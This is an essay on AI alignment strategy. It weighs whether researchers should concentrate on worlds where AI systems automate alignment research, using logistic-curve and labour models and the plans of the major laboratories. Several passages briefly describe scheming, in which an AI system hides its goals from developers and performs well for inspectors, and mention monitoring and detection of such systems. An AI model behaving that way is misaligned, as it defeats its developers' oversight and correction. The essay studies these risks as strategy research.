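# Should alignment research concentrate on the worlds where AI assistance succeeds?

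## The argument and the terms it uses

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. One of its central difficulties is inner alignment, the problem of making a trained system pursue the goal it was trained for rather than another goal that also fits the training data. Suppose a developer trains a program to play a simple video game by rewarding it whenever it reaches a coin. The coin is at the far right of every training level, and the program becomes excellent at the game. But the program has learned to go right, so when the developer moves the coin to the middle of a level, it runs past the coin to the right-hand wall. The developer could not have discovered this from training scores, because going right and reaching the coin earned the same reward every time.

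A game program that hugs a wall is harmless, but a system that runs much of a company could do a great deal of harm if it has learned to look good to its inspectors rather than do the good work its developers wanted. The worst case is scheming, in which an AI system hides its goals from its developers to pursue them later. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) concede that nobody has a clear way to show that training covered enough of the situations a system will meet in use.

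The main worry is future AI systems. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the public version of a memo for staff at the AI company Anthropic, rates most of today's language models as pretty well aligned. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, mostly agrees, but explains in *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) why this is only partly reassuring. People can still read and understand what today's models produce, and developers depend on that when they write training data, inspect transcripts and measure progress. With systems whose actions nobody can follow, developers would be improving a score on a test that they can't look at and don't fully trust. Much research therefore remains to be done on systems that do not yet exist, and many people expect AI to do most of it.

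### Why plans leave the research to AI systems

The idea dates to 2022, when Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, proposed that people stop aiming at a complete solution and build a "minimal viable product" for alignment. The phrase comes from software companies, where it means the simplest version of a product that does its job. Leike used it to mean an AI system aligned well enough and capable enough to speed up the research needed to align its more capable successors.

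Leike argued that people can solve only a small share of all problems, and that a once-and-for-all solution to alignment may lie outside that share. The research system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, since it could work faster and try many more ideas in parallel. People would pick out the good ideas, which Leike thought was easier than coming up with them. The system would not need access to the open internet, and it could even withhold some of what it knew, as long as it was sometimes helpful. It would also let a laboratory use money to make progress in a field that was short of researchers. Leike acknowledged the main drawback, which is that a system that can do alignment research closely resembles one that can speed up AI research in general, and general progress might come faster than progress on alignment.

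In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets a higher bar for the same milestone, requiring AI labour that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He then compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than any person. People could do all the work themselves, or they could first build AI researchers that meet this bar. Carlsmith argues that building these researchers is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so wherever people could succeed alone, they could also succeed with AI researchers, and probably sooner. The route through AI researchers might also work where people alone would fail.

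This comparison shows only that AI assistance is more likely to work than the other route, and both could still fail. Carlsmith himself lists many ways the AI route could fail, including that people may be unable to tell good research from bad, the systems may scheme, or a laboratory may not put in enough time, staff and computing power.

His other reason is speed. If AI speeds up capabilities research while safety research still depends on people, who are slow and few, the safety research will probably not finish in time unless someone slows capabilities research down. Carlsmith wants such restraint but doubts the world will manage much of it.

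AI-assisted alignment is the use of AI systems to do a large part of the research needed to make later AI systems safe. The handoff is the point at which AI systems take over most alignment research and the related decisions. A partial handoff covers only some tasks, such as running experiments but not choosing them. Carlsmith uses "handoff" only for an extreme case, in which people no longer play any meaningful part in ensuring that the research is sound. He points out that a laboratory could have first-rate AI researchers and still check their work.

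OpenAI built a team around Leike's idea in 2023. As the interview podcast AXRP described it in episode *24* (2023), the "Superalignment" team was to solve alignment for superintelligent systems in four years, by building a trustworthy human-level AI alignment researcher and then using it on the rest of the problem. The present plans of the three laboratories differ in how much weight they put on automation:

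- OpenAI intends to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, working under human supervision on alignment as well as on AI in general, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).
- Google DeepMind expects AI systems eventually to do "the vast majority of the cognitive labor relevant to AI safety", as Shah and colleagues put it, but treats automation as a way to go faster and not as its primary aim.
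- Anthropic has been testing its Claude models as alignment researchers, as Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports, and thinks it plausible that its systems could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, although Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets no goal or date for a handoff.

### Two arguments about what to do before the handoff

In both arguments, a "world" is one way the future might go, given what people do not know, such as AI assistance succeeding or AI assistance failing. Assistance succeeds when AI systems produce correct alignment research in time and people use it. Leverage is how much one more unit of effort, such as a year of one researcher's work, changes the chance of a good outcome in a given world.

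The leverage argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems will supply far more research labour than people can.
2. What people prepare now changes how useful that labour is.
3. Where assistance fails, little that people do now would help.
4. Therefore effort should concentrate on the worlds where assistance succeeds.

Concentrating on these worlds is attractive because a small improvement to AI labour can be multiplied across a large amount of work. Suppose that AI systems will one day do the equivalent of 10,000 researcher-years of alignment work. A test or a body of training examples that makes this labour 1 per cent more useful is then worth 100 researcher-years. If two people can build it in a year, they contribute fifty times what they would have by doing alignment research directly. These numbers are invented, and the calculation holds only if the labour is useful to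 begin with. If the systems make errors that nobody notices, additional labour will produce more of them.

Carlsmith observes that the field is young, with few examples of good work to train on and few experts to give feedback, so preparation could include collecting more examples and expert feedback. It could also include working out how to judge AI-written research and developing methods for detecting or preventing scheming. Some laboratory staff already choose their projects partly with such preparation in mind. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, explain that their team at Google DeepMind now works on aligning current Gemini models, in part because near-future versions may themselves drive AI research.

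The argument depends heavily on premise 3, the claim that little would help where assistance fails. There is a decent case for it: if AI systems speed up everything except safety research, a few hundred or a few thousand people are unlikely to keep up. But Carlsmith, who strongly favours automating alignment research, does not go that far. He lists four things that could still help. The problem might be easy enough to solve with a small amount of human labour. Powerful AI might take long enough to arrive that people can do more of the work themselves. Governments might agree on a long pause. Or AI systems might help scientists to emulate human brains in computers, which would supply fast researchers with human values. He thinks it unwise to rely on any of these. That supports a weaker premise, that the options are poor, but a poor option can still be worth some effort if nobody is working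 on it.

The opposing argument, the portfolio argument, is about as short:

1. Nobody knows which world is the actual one.
2. Early effort on a neglected line of work usually achieves more than further effort on a crowded one.
3. Some lines of work take years, so people cannot wait to start them until assistance has visibly failed.
4. Therefore people should spread their effort, so that something useful exists in many possible worlds.

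Shah and colleagues lean this way in less central parts of their plan. They favour methods that a developer could apply at short notice, since powerful systems may arrive by 2030. But they also say it is worth investing in slower research such as agent foundations (the theoretical study of goal-directed systems), the basic science of deep learning, and formal methods, which use mathematical proof to verify software.

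Someone can accept that AI labour will be vast and that preparation improves it, and still prefer to spread research effort. The disagreement is over how bad the alternatives are and how quickly the returns on preparation fall as more people work on it.

### Four kinds of world

Dividing worlds into those where AI assistance succeeds and those where it fails is not enough to decide where effort should go. Each group also needs to be divided by whether effort makes a difference.

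| Kind of world | What settles the outcome | Work that pays now |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance succeeds whatever people do | AI systems do the research well without special preparation | None |
| Assistance succeeds only if people prepare for it | The quality of the preparation | Preparation for the handoff |
| Assistance fails, but other work saves the situation | Human research, safeguards or a slowdown | That other work |
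| Assistance fails and nothing saves the situation | The problem is too hard for the time available | None |

The table makes sense only if everything except the effort itself is fixed within a world, including how hard alignment is, how fast AI improves, and how governments tend to react. Effort changes the outcome only in the two middle rows. Leverage is zero in the top row, where people would get the good outcome anyway, and in the bottom row, where they can't get it at all.

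The expected marginal value of a line of work is then the sum of its leverage in each world, weighted by the probability of that world. Suppose a person gives the four rows probabilities of 40, 20, 10 and 30 per cent. One unit of preparation raises the chance of success by 2 percentage points where preparation matters, and one unit of other work raises it by 3 points where other work matters. Preparation is then worth 0.20 × 2 = 0.4 points, and other work is worth 0.10 × 3 = 0.3 points. If the person then decides that AI assistance will need less help than they had thought, they might move 10 percentage points from "only if people prepare" to "whatever people do". Preparation would then be worth only 0.2 points, less than other work, even though the total probability that assistance can succeed would still be 60 per cent.

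So confidence that AI assistance will work is a reason to concentrate on it only if the success depends on preparation that would not otherwise happen. Some of the preparation may happen anyway. Carlsmith notes that difficulties in judging AI output hold back many kinds of profitable automation, so companies will work hard on them for commercial reasons. He also cautions that the commercial fixes may come too late, and that parts of alignment research may be unusually hard to judge. Leike now expects the automated alignment researcher to arrive through many small improvements to existing models. That would suggest a sizeable top row if ordinary product development supplied those improvements, but he insists that people still have to do the work.

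Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks the middle rows together deserve quite a lot of probability. *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, quotes his view that "risk is very elastic to how much people try". It also reports his estimate that political will for international coordination, together with serious investment in safety, could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7 per cent. This estimate is one person's judgement, and because it combines a political remedy with a technical one, it does not help divide the probability between the two middle rows.

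The rows also simplify reality. If the chance of success follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as effort grows, leverage is greatest in the middle of the curve and small, but not zero, at the ends. Some projects are useful in both middle rows. A reliable way to detect scheming would make AI researchers safer to use and, if it found schemers, would help people justify a slowdown.

### Which evidence bears on which premise

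Premise 1, that AI systems will supply most of the labour, is the easiest claim to measure. Researchers can break alignment work into tasks and check which ones AI systems already do, or they can count hours. OpenAI, for example, reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for each workday of human labour. Hours are a crude measure, since an agent can spend a day on something worthless. The premise may also hold for only some research. Carlsmith expects the most trouble with conceptual research, where people must judge results by argument because they cannot check them by experiment or proof.

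Experiments can test whether preparation changes how useful AI labour is (premise 2). The natural design is to give AI systems the same research problem with and without some preparation, such as a better test or more expert examples, and compare the results. A clear difference would support the premise, at least for similar problems. It would not show whether somebody would have done the preparation anyway for commercial reasons. The record of what laboratories choose to fund is better evidence on that question.

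No laboratory experiment can settle whether anything would help where AI assistance fails (premise 3). The evidence comes from scenario analyses, which work through how a failure might unfold and what people could still do, and from the historical record of slowdowns, safeguards and research without AI help. The two sides disagree most about this premise, and the evidence on it is the weakest of the three.

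Even if all three premises are true, concentration could be a mistake, because the hundredth person working on preparation might add less than the first person working on something else. Whether that happens depends on how much each additional person adds to each kind of work, which the premises don't specify.

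## Models of where effort counts most

People who disagree about AI risk often describe their positions with the S-shaped logistic curve, on which extra effort counts most in the middle. Researchers can also use the curve to calculate how much better it is to work on one world than another.

### The logistic curve

The calculation starts from the odds of success, p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. A probability of 0.8 therefore means odds of 4 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero when p is 0.5, negative below that and positive above it. The same increase in log-odds changes the probability less when it is near 0 or 1. Adding one unit raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.73, but raises 0.98 only to 0.993.

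Suppose that one unit of effort always adds the same small amount, d, to the log-odds. If x stands for the log-odds, then p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and the slope of p with respect to x is p(1 − p). It follows that

gain in probability ≈ d × p(1 − p)

The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.09 when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and just under 0.01 when p is 0.01 or 0.99. The same effort therefore gains about 25 times as much when the chance of success is 50 per cent as when it is 1 or 99 per cent.

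Effort may add a constant amount to the log-odds because success depends on passing a threshold. Suppose alignment succeeds if the quality of the research done by some deadline exceeds a level T, and luck moves that quality up or down around an average, m. If the luck follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with slightly fatter tails than the normal distribution, then the log-odds of success are (m − T)/s, where s measures how much luck affects the quality. Work that raises m by one unit adds 1/s to the log-odds, however high T is. So two people who disagree about how hard alignment is can still agree about how much a project adds to the log-odds.

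### Log-odds as a measure and as a goal

Suppose an optimist thinks humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving the arrival of advanced AI, and a pessimist thinks it has a 1 per cent chance. After a research breakthrough, the optimist's estimate rises to 90 per cent and the pessimist's to 2 per cent. These are gains of ten percentage points and one percentage point, but in log-odds they are similar, at 0.81 and 0.70. The two nearly agree about how much the research helped, and disagree about how likely survival was before it.

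Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who thinks alignment is extremely hard and humanity very likely doomed, proposed in 2022 that people judge their work by how much it adds to the log-odds of survival. He called pursuing such gains "dying with dignity". *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply, quotes his complaint that "doubling our chances of survival will only take them from 0% to 0%". On the log-odds scale, though, doubling a tiny chance always adds about 0.69. The reply accepts log-odds as the thing to maximise, and objects mainly that the name makes people think of giving up.

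Log-odds are a good measure of what a project adds, but a poor final goal. A coin toss between a 0.1 per cent and a 1 per cent chance of survival is better than a guaranteed 0.5 per cent chance, since it gives 0.55 per cent overall. But its average log-odds correspond to a chance of only about 0.32 per cent, so someone who maximised average log-odds would turn it down. One defence is that log-odds are a short-term target for people whose chance is very low and who expect many more opportunities to raise it, much as a gambler who expects to place many bets stakes only a fraction of the bankroll on each. Even on this defence, the final goal is a higher probability of survival.

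Measured in log-odds, a project that adds 0.1 in a nearly hopeless world looks as good as one that adds 0.1 in a promising world. One has to convert the gains into probability to see the reason to prefer the promising world.

The conversion depends on where people are on the curve. If Yudkowsky is right, they are at the bottom, where almost nothing they do changes the probability much. On a more hopeful view, the outcome could still go many ways. AI systems of roughly human ability might be easy to align with fairly ordinary precautions, such as using some systems to look for faults in others, and there could soon be enough of them to help control more dangerous ones. A good outcome would then be possible even if people handled the problem badly, and each improvement in research, security or regulation would make it more likely. Greenblatt thinks the risk depends a great deal on how hard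 people try, which also puts them well away from the ends of the curve. These views don't prove that the chance is middling, but the arguments for near-certain doom are not conclusive either.

People may also be near the bottom of the curve in one world and near the middle in another, and the leverage argument depends on this difference.

### One project for each world

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI assistance has a 0.5 probability of working. If it works, the chance of a good outcome is 0.7. This is less than 1 because one laboratory might use excellent AI-written safety research while another ignores it. If assistance fails, the chance is 0.03, though whether that is realistic depends on what people could still do without AI help.

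Now consider two projects of equal cost. Each adds 0.1 to the log-odds in the world it targets and does nothing in the other. Their gains in overall probability are:

- assistance works: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.0105
- assistance fails: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.03 × 0.97 ≈ 0.0015

The project for the world where assistance works is about seven times as valuable. The two worlds are equally likely, so the difference comes from the curve being steeper at 0.7 than at 0.03.

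The result is sensitive to the inputs. The table changes one number at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Change to the example | Gain from the project for "assistance works" | Gain from the project for "assistance fails" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.0105 | 0.0015 | 7.2 |
| Success with assistance is 0.9 | 0.0045 | 0.0015 | 3.1 |
| Success with assistance is 0.97 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 1.0 |
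| Success with assistance is 0.99 | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.3 |
| Success without assistance is 0.1 | 0.0105 | 0.0045 | 2.3 |
| Probability that assistance works is 12% | 0.0025 | 0.0026 | 1.0 |

Someone very optimistic about AI assistance should therefore not concentrate on the worlds where it works. If the probability of success with assistance is already 0.97, there is as little room to improve that world as to rescue the other. The probability that assistance works matters less than one might expect, since it has to fall from 50 per cent to about 12 per cent before the two projects are equally good.

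The shape of the curve also matters somewhat. If the luck in the threshold model follows a normal distribution instead of a logistic one, and both projects raise the average quality of research by the same amount, the ratio falls from about 7 to about 5.

The assumption that both projects add the same amount to the log-odds is more questionable. Supporters of the leverage argument would say it understates the effect of preparation, which a large amount of AI labour multiplies. If the preparation project adds 0.2 instead of 0.1, the ratio roughly doubles. But the alternatives may gain more from each extra person, because fewer people work on them. To match a preparation project that adds 0.1, a project for the world where assistance fails would have to add about 0.54 to the log-odds there. This is a little over five times as much, rather than seven, because the curve gets steeper as the probability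 rises from 0.03.

A project that adds 0.1 in both worlds gains 0.0120, only 14 per cent more than the project aimed solely at the world where assistance works. Making a project useful in both worlds is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces the project's effect by less than about 12 per cent.

### Projects that make assistance work

Some projects turn worlds where assistance would have failed into worlds where it succeeds. If q is the probability that assistance works, the overall chance of a good outcome is

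0.7q + 0.03(1 − q)

Raising q by one percentage point adds 0.01 × (0.7 − 0.03) = 0.0067. A project would therefore have to raise q by about 1.6 percentage points to match the project worth 0.0105.

Nobody knows whether it is reasonable to expect a project to raise q by 1.6 points, but we can treat such a project like the earlier two and assume it adds 0.1 to the log-odds that assistance works. Starting from 50 per cent, this raises q by about 2.5 points and the chance of a good outcome by 0.0168, more than either of the earlier projects does. If q is only 12 per cent, where the earlier projects tie, the same change in log-odds raises the chance of a good outcome by about 0.0071, nearly three times as much as either of them.

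This changes what the leverage argument recommends. Much of the preparation that people propose helps determine whether AI assistance succeeds at all. For example, where subtle errors would otherwise ruin AI-written research, a method that catches them makes assistance succeed. In that case, trying to make assistance succeed is better advice than the argument's literal conclusion, which is to assume that AI systems will do good alignment research and to work on what could still go wrong afterwards, such as a developer ignoring the results.

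The gain comes only from raising q itself, not just someone's estimate of it. Suppose an experiment shows that AI systems are better at alignment research than a person had thought, and the person's estimate of q rises from 50 to 60 per cent. The AI systems are no better than before, so the finding helps only if someone uses it to choose better projects. Work can also lower q. A test that makes bad research look sound could persuade a laboratory to rely on that research, and each percentage point lost from q would mean a loss of the same 0.0067.

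### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

The models so far assume that the chance of success in each world is known. In practice, a person who says "0.7" may be unsure whether the problem is easy or nearly impossible. *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, shows why this matters with the example of a campaign to pass a bill in a city council. In one version, the council members are undecided and the bill has an even chance. In the other, most members will follow the mayor, who has already decided, but the campaigner doesn't know which way. The campaigner still puts the chance at even, but lobbying the members is much less likely to change the result.

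The essay turns this into a model. As before, effort adds a constant amount d to the log-odds, so its gain is d × p(1 − p). But p is now uncertain, with an average value m and a variance V, which measures how widely the possible values spread around the average. The average of p(1 − p) is the average of p minus the average of p². Since the average of p² equals m² + V, it follows that

expected gain ≈ d × [m(1 − m) − V]

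Uncertainty about p always reduces the expected gain. In the extreme case, p is either 0 or 1 and nobody knows which, so V equals m(1 − m) and effort achieves nothing. If p is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the expected gain falls by a third. Under the Jeffreys prior, a standard way of representing ignorance that puts more weight near 0 and 1, it falls by half.

Forethought applies the model to the chance that humanity, if it survives, goes on to reach a mostly great future. The essay's best guess is that this chance is probably near zero, with about a 10 per cent probability that it lies between 0.1 and 0.95 and a small probability that it is near 1. This uncertainty makes work on that goal about 60 per cent less effective than it would be if people knew the chance for certain. The reduction is smaller for work on survival, partly because near misses with nuclear weapons suggest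 that survival was never guaranteed. The essay calls the overall change modest because estimates in this area are so rough that a factor of two is small. The formula also applies to alignment research, but these figures do not, because they are judgements about the long-run future.

In the earlier example, the overall chance of a good outcome was 0.365. If the chance were 0.365 in every world, a project that added 0.1 to the log-odds everywhere would raise it by 0.0232. Because the chance is instead 0.7 in some worlds and 0.03 in the others, the project raises the overall chance by only 0.0120, about half as much.

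The same thing can happen within the world where assistance works. Suppose that 0.7 is an average over two possibilities. There is a 70 per cent chance that AI researchers make alignment easy, so that the probability of success is 0.98, and a 30 per cent chance that other problems reduce it to 0.05. Both possibilities lie near the ends of the curve, so the project for this world loses its sevenfold advantage although the average is still 0.7. It now gains only 0.0014, slightly less than the 0.0015 from the project for the failing world.

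The 0.03 could also be an average of extremes. Perhaps there is a 6 per cent chance that human research or a slowdown gives an even chance of success, and otherwise the situation is hopeless. The project for the failing world would then gain about 0.0008, and the project for the world where assistance works would again be ahead, by a factor of just under two. Uncertainty therefore favours whichever world people can more confidently place near the middle of the curve.

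Forethought recommends preferring problems of known difficulty, other things being equal. But knowing a problem's difficulty doesn't by itself make the problem easier to influence, and someone who learns that success has a probability of 0.98 has learned that little is left to do. If people could find out whether assistance will work before choosing a project, they could always pick the right one. In the original example, this would raise the expected gain from 0.0105 to 0.0120. The improvement is small because, with those numbers, even the right project achieves little where assistance fails.

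The formula also requires d to be unrelated to p. This may be false for alignment, since whatever makes a world hopeless could also make each unit of research less productive there. Research would then produce smaller log-odds gains where the curve is already flat, which would strengthen the argument for concentrating on more promising worlds.

### When nobody knows how much research is needed

Another way to model difficulty is by the amount of research needed to solve the problem, which might be twice as much as people have done so far or a thousand times as much. Someone with little idea of the amount could spread their credence evenly over doublings, so that going from 100 to 200 researcher-years is as likely to solve the problem as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

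The benefit of adding one more researcher can be much smaller than the average benefit per researcher. Suppose each doubling of the field, starting from one researcher, adds 1 percentage point to the chance of success. A thousand researchers then add about 10 points, or 0.01 points each on average. But the first 500 supply about 9 of those points, and the thousandth researcher adds only about 0.0014, so someone who used the average to decide whether to become that researcher would overestimate their effect about sevenfold.

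The model can also make a bad situation look less hopeless. Suppose that AI assistance fails and that the human research done so far has a 3 per cent chance of being enough. If a person thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the solution lies within the next ten doublings of research, and that it is equally likely to lie in any of them, then the next doubling adds 3 percentage points, which doubles the chance of success. But ten doublings means about a thousand times as much research, and human researchers could probably manage only the first few doublings in the time available.

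AI labour could supply many more doublings, which is a good reason to want it. But in this model the value of preparation hardly grows with the amount of AI labour, contrary to how it is often described. Suppose again that each doubling of useful research adds 3 points, and that nearly all of the research will come from AI systems. Preparation that makes their labour 1 per cent more useful then adds about 0.04 points, whether they do 100,000 researcher-years of work or 100 million. More AI labour does make preparation more valuable relative to direct human research, but only because a year of that research is then worth less.

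Each doubling of effort may not be equally likely to produce the solution. Ten people with compatible skills and a good laboratory might achieve something that none of them could come close to alone, in which case the tenth adds more than the first. A smooth curve is a reasonable average over many such possibilities, but it doesn't reliably predict what any particular team will achieve.

### When several things have to go right

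AI assistance helps only if the research is correct and people use it. When success requires several conditions, making one more likely is worth more where the others are likely to hold. Forethought therefore suggests being optimistic about the other conditions when deciding how to work on one.

Suppose there is an even chance that the leading laboratories are willing to act on safety research. They use correct results with probability 0.9 if they are willing and 0.1 if they aren't. A researcher can develop one of two methods for checking AI-written research. The first needs a laboratory's cooperation, and would raise the chance of correct research by 2 percentage points if the laboratories are willing and do nothing otherwise. The second is for outsiders, and would raise that chance by 3 points if the laboratories are unwilling and do nothing otherwise. On average, the second method raises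 the chance of correct research more, by 1.5 points compared with 1. But it raises the chance that correct research exists and is in use by only 0.5 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.15 points, compared with 0.5 × 2 × 0.9 = 0.9 points for the first.

This is a good argument for planning around worlds where other things go well, and it does not require believing that they will. The calculation still includes the 50 per cent chance that the laboratories are unwilling, which simply assuming cooperation would leave out.

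*Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* defends a similar strategy with an example from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly works out which cards, called "outs", could still win the game, and plays to be ready if one turns up. By analogy, the essay argues that it is legitimate to work on one necessary part of a plan even if the other parts will probably not come together in time. It also recommends spending most effort looking for outs, since no plan for AI is yet as clear as a winning card. Several commenters replied that the analogy is dangerous because people working on AI cannot work out every remaining way to win, as a card player often can, and a drastic attempt to exploit the one they have noticed could destroy others they haven't.

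## Models of work done now and work left to AI systems

If AI systems will do most alignment research, much of what people do now may turn out to be obviated work, research that the systems would have done later with little effort. But current work may also teach people how to direct the systems, which could make it more important than it would have been without AI. The outcome depends on how much AI labour becomes available and how it combines with human work.

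### How much labour a month could buy

Lead time is how many months the leading developer is ahead of its closest competitor, and the developer can spend those months on safety. In 2023 Lukas Finnveden, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much AI research a developer could get from each month of lead time. In his simple model, the developer improves its systems until further progress would be dangerous, then stops and puts everything into alignment research until its competitors catch up.

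Finnveden measured the research in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models produce. He assumed the following:

- The developer trains its model for a year on a quarter of the AI chips that existed in early 2023. The same chips can then run enough copies to produce about 23 million tokens per second.
- Each copy produces 50 tokens per second.
- It takes 100 tokens to match one second of a human researcher's work, split among ten copies that work side by side.

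A team of ten copies therefore produces 500 tokens per second and works five times as fast as a person. It also works 24 hours a day instead of eight, so it does 15 months of human work in one month. Finnveden concluded that each month of lead would be like having 15,000 human researchers for 15 months.

Finnveden's estimate that a month of lead is worth about 19,000 researcher-years of work seems too low by a factor of three. Finnveden divided 230,000, the number of researcher-seconds of work done each second, by 15. The 15 includes a factor of three for the longer working day, but the 230,000 does not. If a team produces 500 tokens per second, 23 million tokens per second is enough for 46,000 teams, which makes a month of lead worth 57,500 researcher-years.

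The inputs are much more uncertain than that. Finnveden said he more or less made up the figure of 100 tokens, and if the true number is 1,000, the corrected result falls to 5,750 researcher-years. In the other direction, he calculated that a model trained with 1,000 times as much computation, in four months instead of twelve, could run about 100 times as many copies.

He also listed ways the plan could go wrong. The research might need human supervisors, who are slow and few. Someone could steal the model, which would end the lead at once. A developer also needs good evidence that its systems are safe, and getting that evidence is harder than making the systems safe.

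Adding up hours of AI labour is questionable. *Does AI speed up research?* compares an AI agent to a robot that picks every apple up to a certain height. As of March 2026, agents seemed able to find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of professional labour, but running an agent twice did not yield two weeks' worth. Many of the 46,000 teams might likewise find the same easy results.

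Finnveden pointed out that the amount of work AI systems can safely do depends on how well the developer has prepared. Anyone who plans to rely on AI labour would therefore want people to do a lot of alignment research in advance, and the kind of research they do matters.

### Adding and multiplying

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025), contrasts two simple models. In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain total amount of research, regardless of how much is done by people and how much by AI systems. He thinks this model is behind the common remark that most safety work will happen at "crunch time", shortly before AI becomes extremely powerful. He also sees it in the case for a temporary pause in AI development, since buying time helps most if research will go faster later.

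In the multiplicative model, people manage AI researchers as a professor supervises graduate students. The main limit on progress is how well people can direct and judge the research, so whatever they learn now makes all the later AI labour more productive.

Suppose people do 300 researcher-years of alignment work before the handoff, and AI systems then do 10,000, as in the earlier example. In the additive model, 1 per cent more human work adds 3 researcher-years, whereas in the multiplicative model, 1 per cent better direction adds the equivalent of 100.

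These two improvements may not take the same effort. If someone has 3 researcher-years available, using them to improve direction is better than doing the research directly as long as direction improves by more than 0.03 per cent, because 0.03 per cent of the AI systems' 10,000 researcher-years is 3. The break-even point falls as AI labour grows. If the AI systems were going to do only 300 researcher-years of work, it would be 1 per cent.

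The comparison changes if, as before, each doubling of research adds 3 percentage points to the chance of success. Without AI, adding 3 researcher-years to 300 would raise the chance by about 0.04 points. Directing research 1 per cent better adds the same amount when AI systems do nearly all the work. But if AI systems will add another 10,000 researcher-years, the 3 extra human ones raise the chance by only 0.001 points. AI therefore removes nearly all the value of direct research, without making better direction more valuable than direct research would have been without AI.

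There are also possibilities beyond these two models. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a set of tasks and combines the output of each task, r, with a generalised mean:

research = (average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

The parameter θ determines how far high output on one task can make up for low output on another. When θ is 1, the formula is an ordinary average, which adds the outputs. As θ approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies them. When θ is negative, the weakest tasks limit the output of the whole project, and Jones assumes that this is the usual case in research.

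Suppose research consists of two equally important tasks. People direct the work and AI systems carry it out. Each task starts with an output of 1, and then the AI systems become 100 times as productive.

| How the tasks combine | Total research after the AI improvement | Extra research from 1% better direction |
|---|---|---|
| Adding (θ = 1) | 50.5 | 0.01% |
| Multiplying (θ = 0) | 10 | 0.5% |
| Bottlenecks (θ = −1) | 2.0 | 1% |

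If θ is −1, the AI improvement doesn't quite double the amount of research, and nearly all further progress has to come from better direction. So if Jones is right about bottlenecks, the multiplicative model may understate how much good direction matters. But the table assumes that people keep directing the research, and human skill at this stops being a bottleneck once AI systems can do it well.

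In a reply to Gietelink Oldenziel, one commenter expects this to happen fairly soon. Someone who wants AI systems to solve a particular problem could study it now to supervise the systems later. Or they could develop oversight methods, such as monitoring the systems' reasoning or having them debate each other, so that a developer can use more powerful models at the same risk. The commenter thinks oversight methods will help more, because developers will soon have enough knowledgeable supervision but may still be unable to use their best models safely.

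Oversight methods also help with every problem. If AI labour is divided evenly among ten problems, a method that makes all of it 1 per cent more useful is as good as expertise that makes the work on one problem 10 per cent more useful.

Gietelink Oldenziel answered that nobody can measure the chance that an AI system will cause a catastrophe, so "the same risk" has no clear meaning. Experts' estimates of the chance of doom range from 0.0001 to 99 per cent. He doesn't know whether they will converge, but he thinks that without progress in fundamental research even an agreed number would not reflect the real risk. The commenter replied that experts would disagree much less about a particular model, used in a particular way, after extensive tests. A developer could also ask whether its safety team is equally worried about two plans. This is a workable way to compare them, but the team could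 misjudge both.

The two sides disagree about which preparation most improves direction, and either answer fits the multiplicative model. Another commenter added that AI multiplies competence and that some people's competence is negative. This commenter gets useful answers from language models only on questions they could almost have answered themselves, because they must first reject several convincing wrong answers.

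### Reasons to work early and reasons to wait

The question of when to work on a distant risk predates the current plans for automation. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that people are "nearsighted" about the future. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may later learn that another risk was more important, that a different approach was needed, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. They could have achieved more by waiting until they knew what was needed.

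Ord described four reasons to start early despite this:

- **Course setting:** if people are working on the wrong things, it is better to find out sooner.
- **Self-improvement:** skills and good organisations are useful for longer if people acquire them earlier.
- **Growth:** early recruits can recruit others.
- **Serial depth:** some research has to happen in stages, much as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next.

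He was least sure about serial depth, because he didn't know how many years ahead such research has to begin. Overall, he thought specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much.

For these figures, Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI was about 25 to 35 years away, based on a survey of experts. Much shorter timelines weaken both parts of the argument, because people can see the problem more clearly when it is close and growth has less time to compound. If the results of an hour of recruitment grow by 20 per cent a year, they amount to about 95 hours after 25 years, but only about 2 hours after four years.

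AI labour gives people a further reason to wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use the example of drug discovery. If AI will soon find new drugs much faster than people can, investing heavily in searching by hand now will make little difference after that. The early work still helps patients who get a drug before then. Similarly, alignment research that AI systems would later redo can still matter if a developer needs the results first.

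MacAskill and Moorhouse think some problems besides alignment can wait, but they give three kinds of exception. They are responding to the view that alignment is the only problem worth preparing for, because a misaligned superintelligence would take over and make other problems irrelevant, while an aligned one would solve them.

Some problems arise before AI can help with them. For example, a small group could use moderately advanced AI to seize power. It would then control the more advanced systems that might have helped restore the balance of power.

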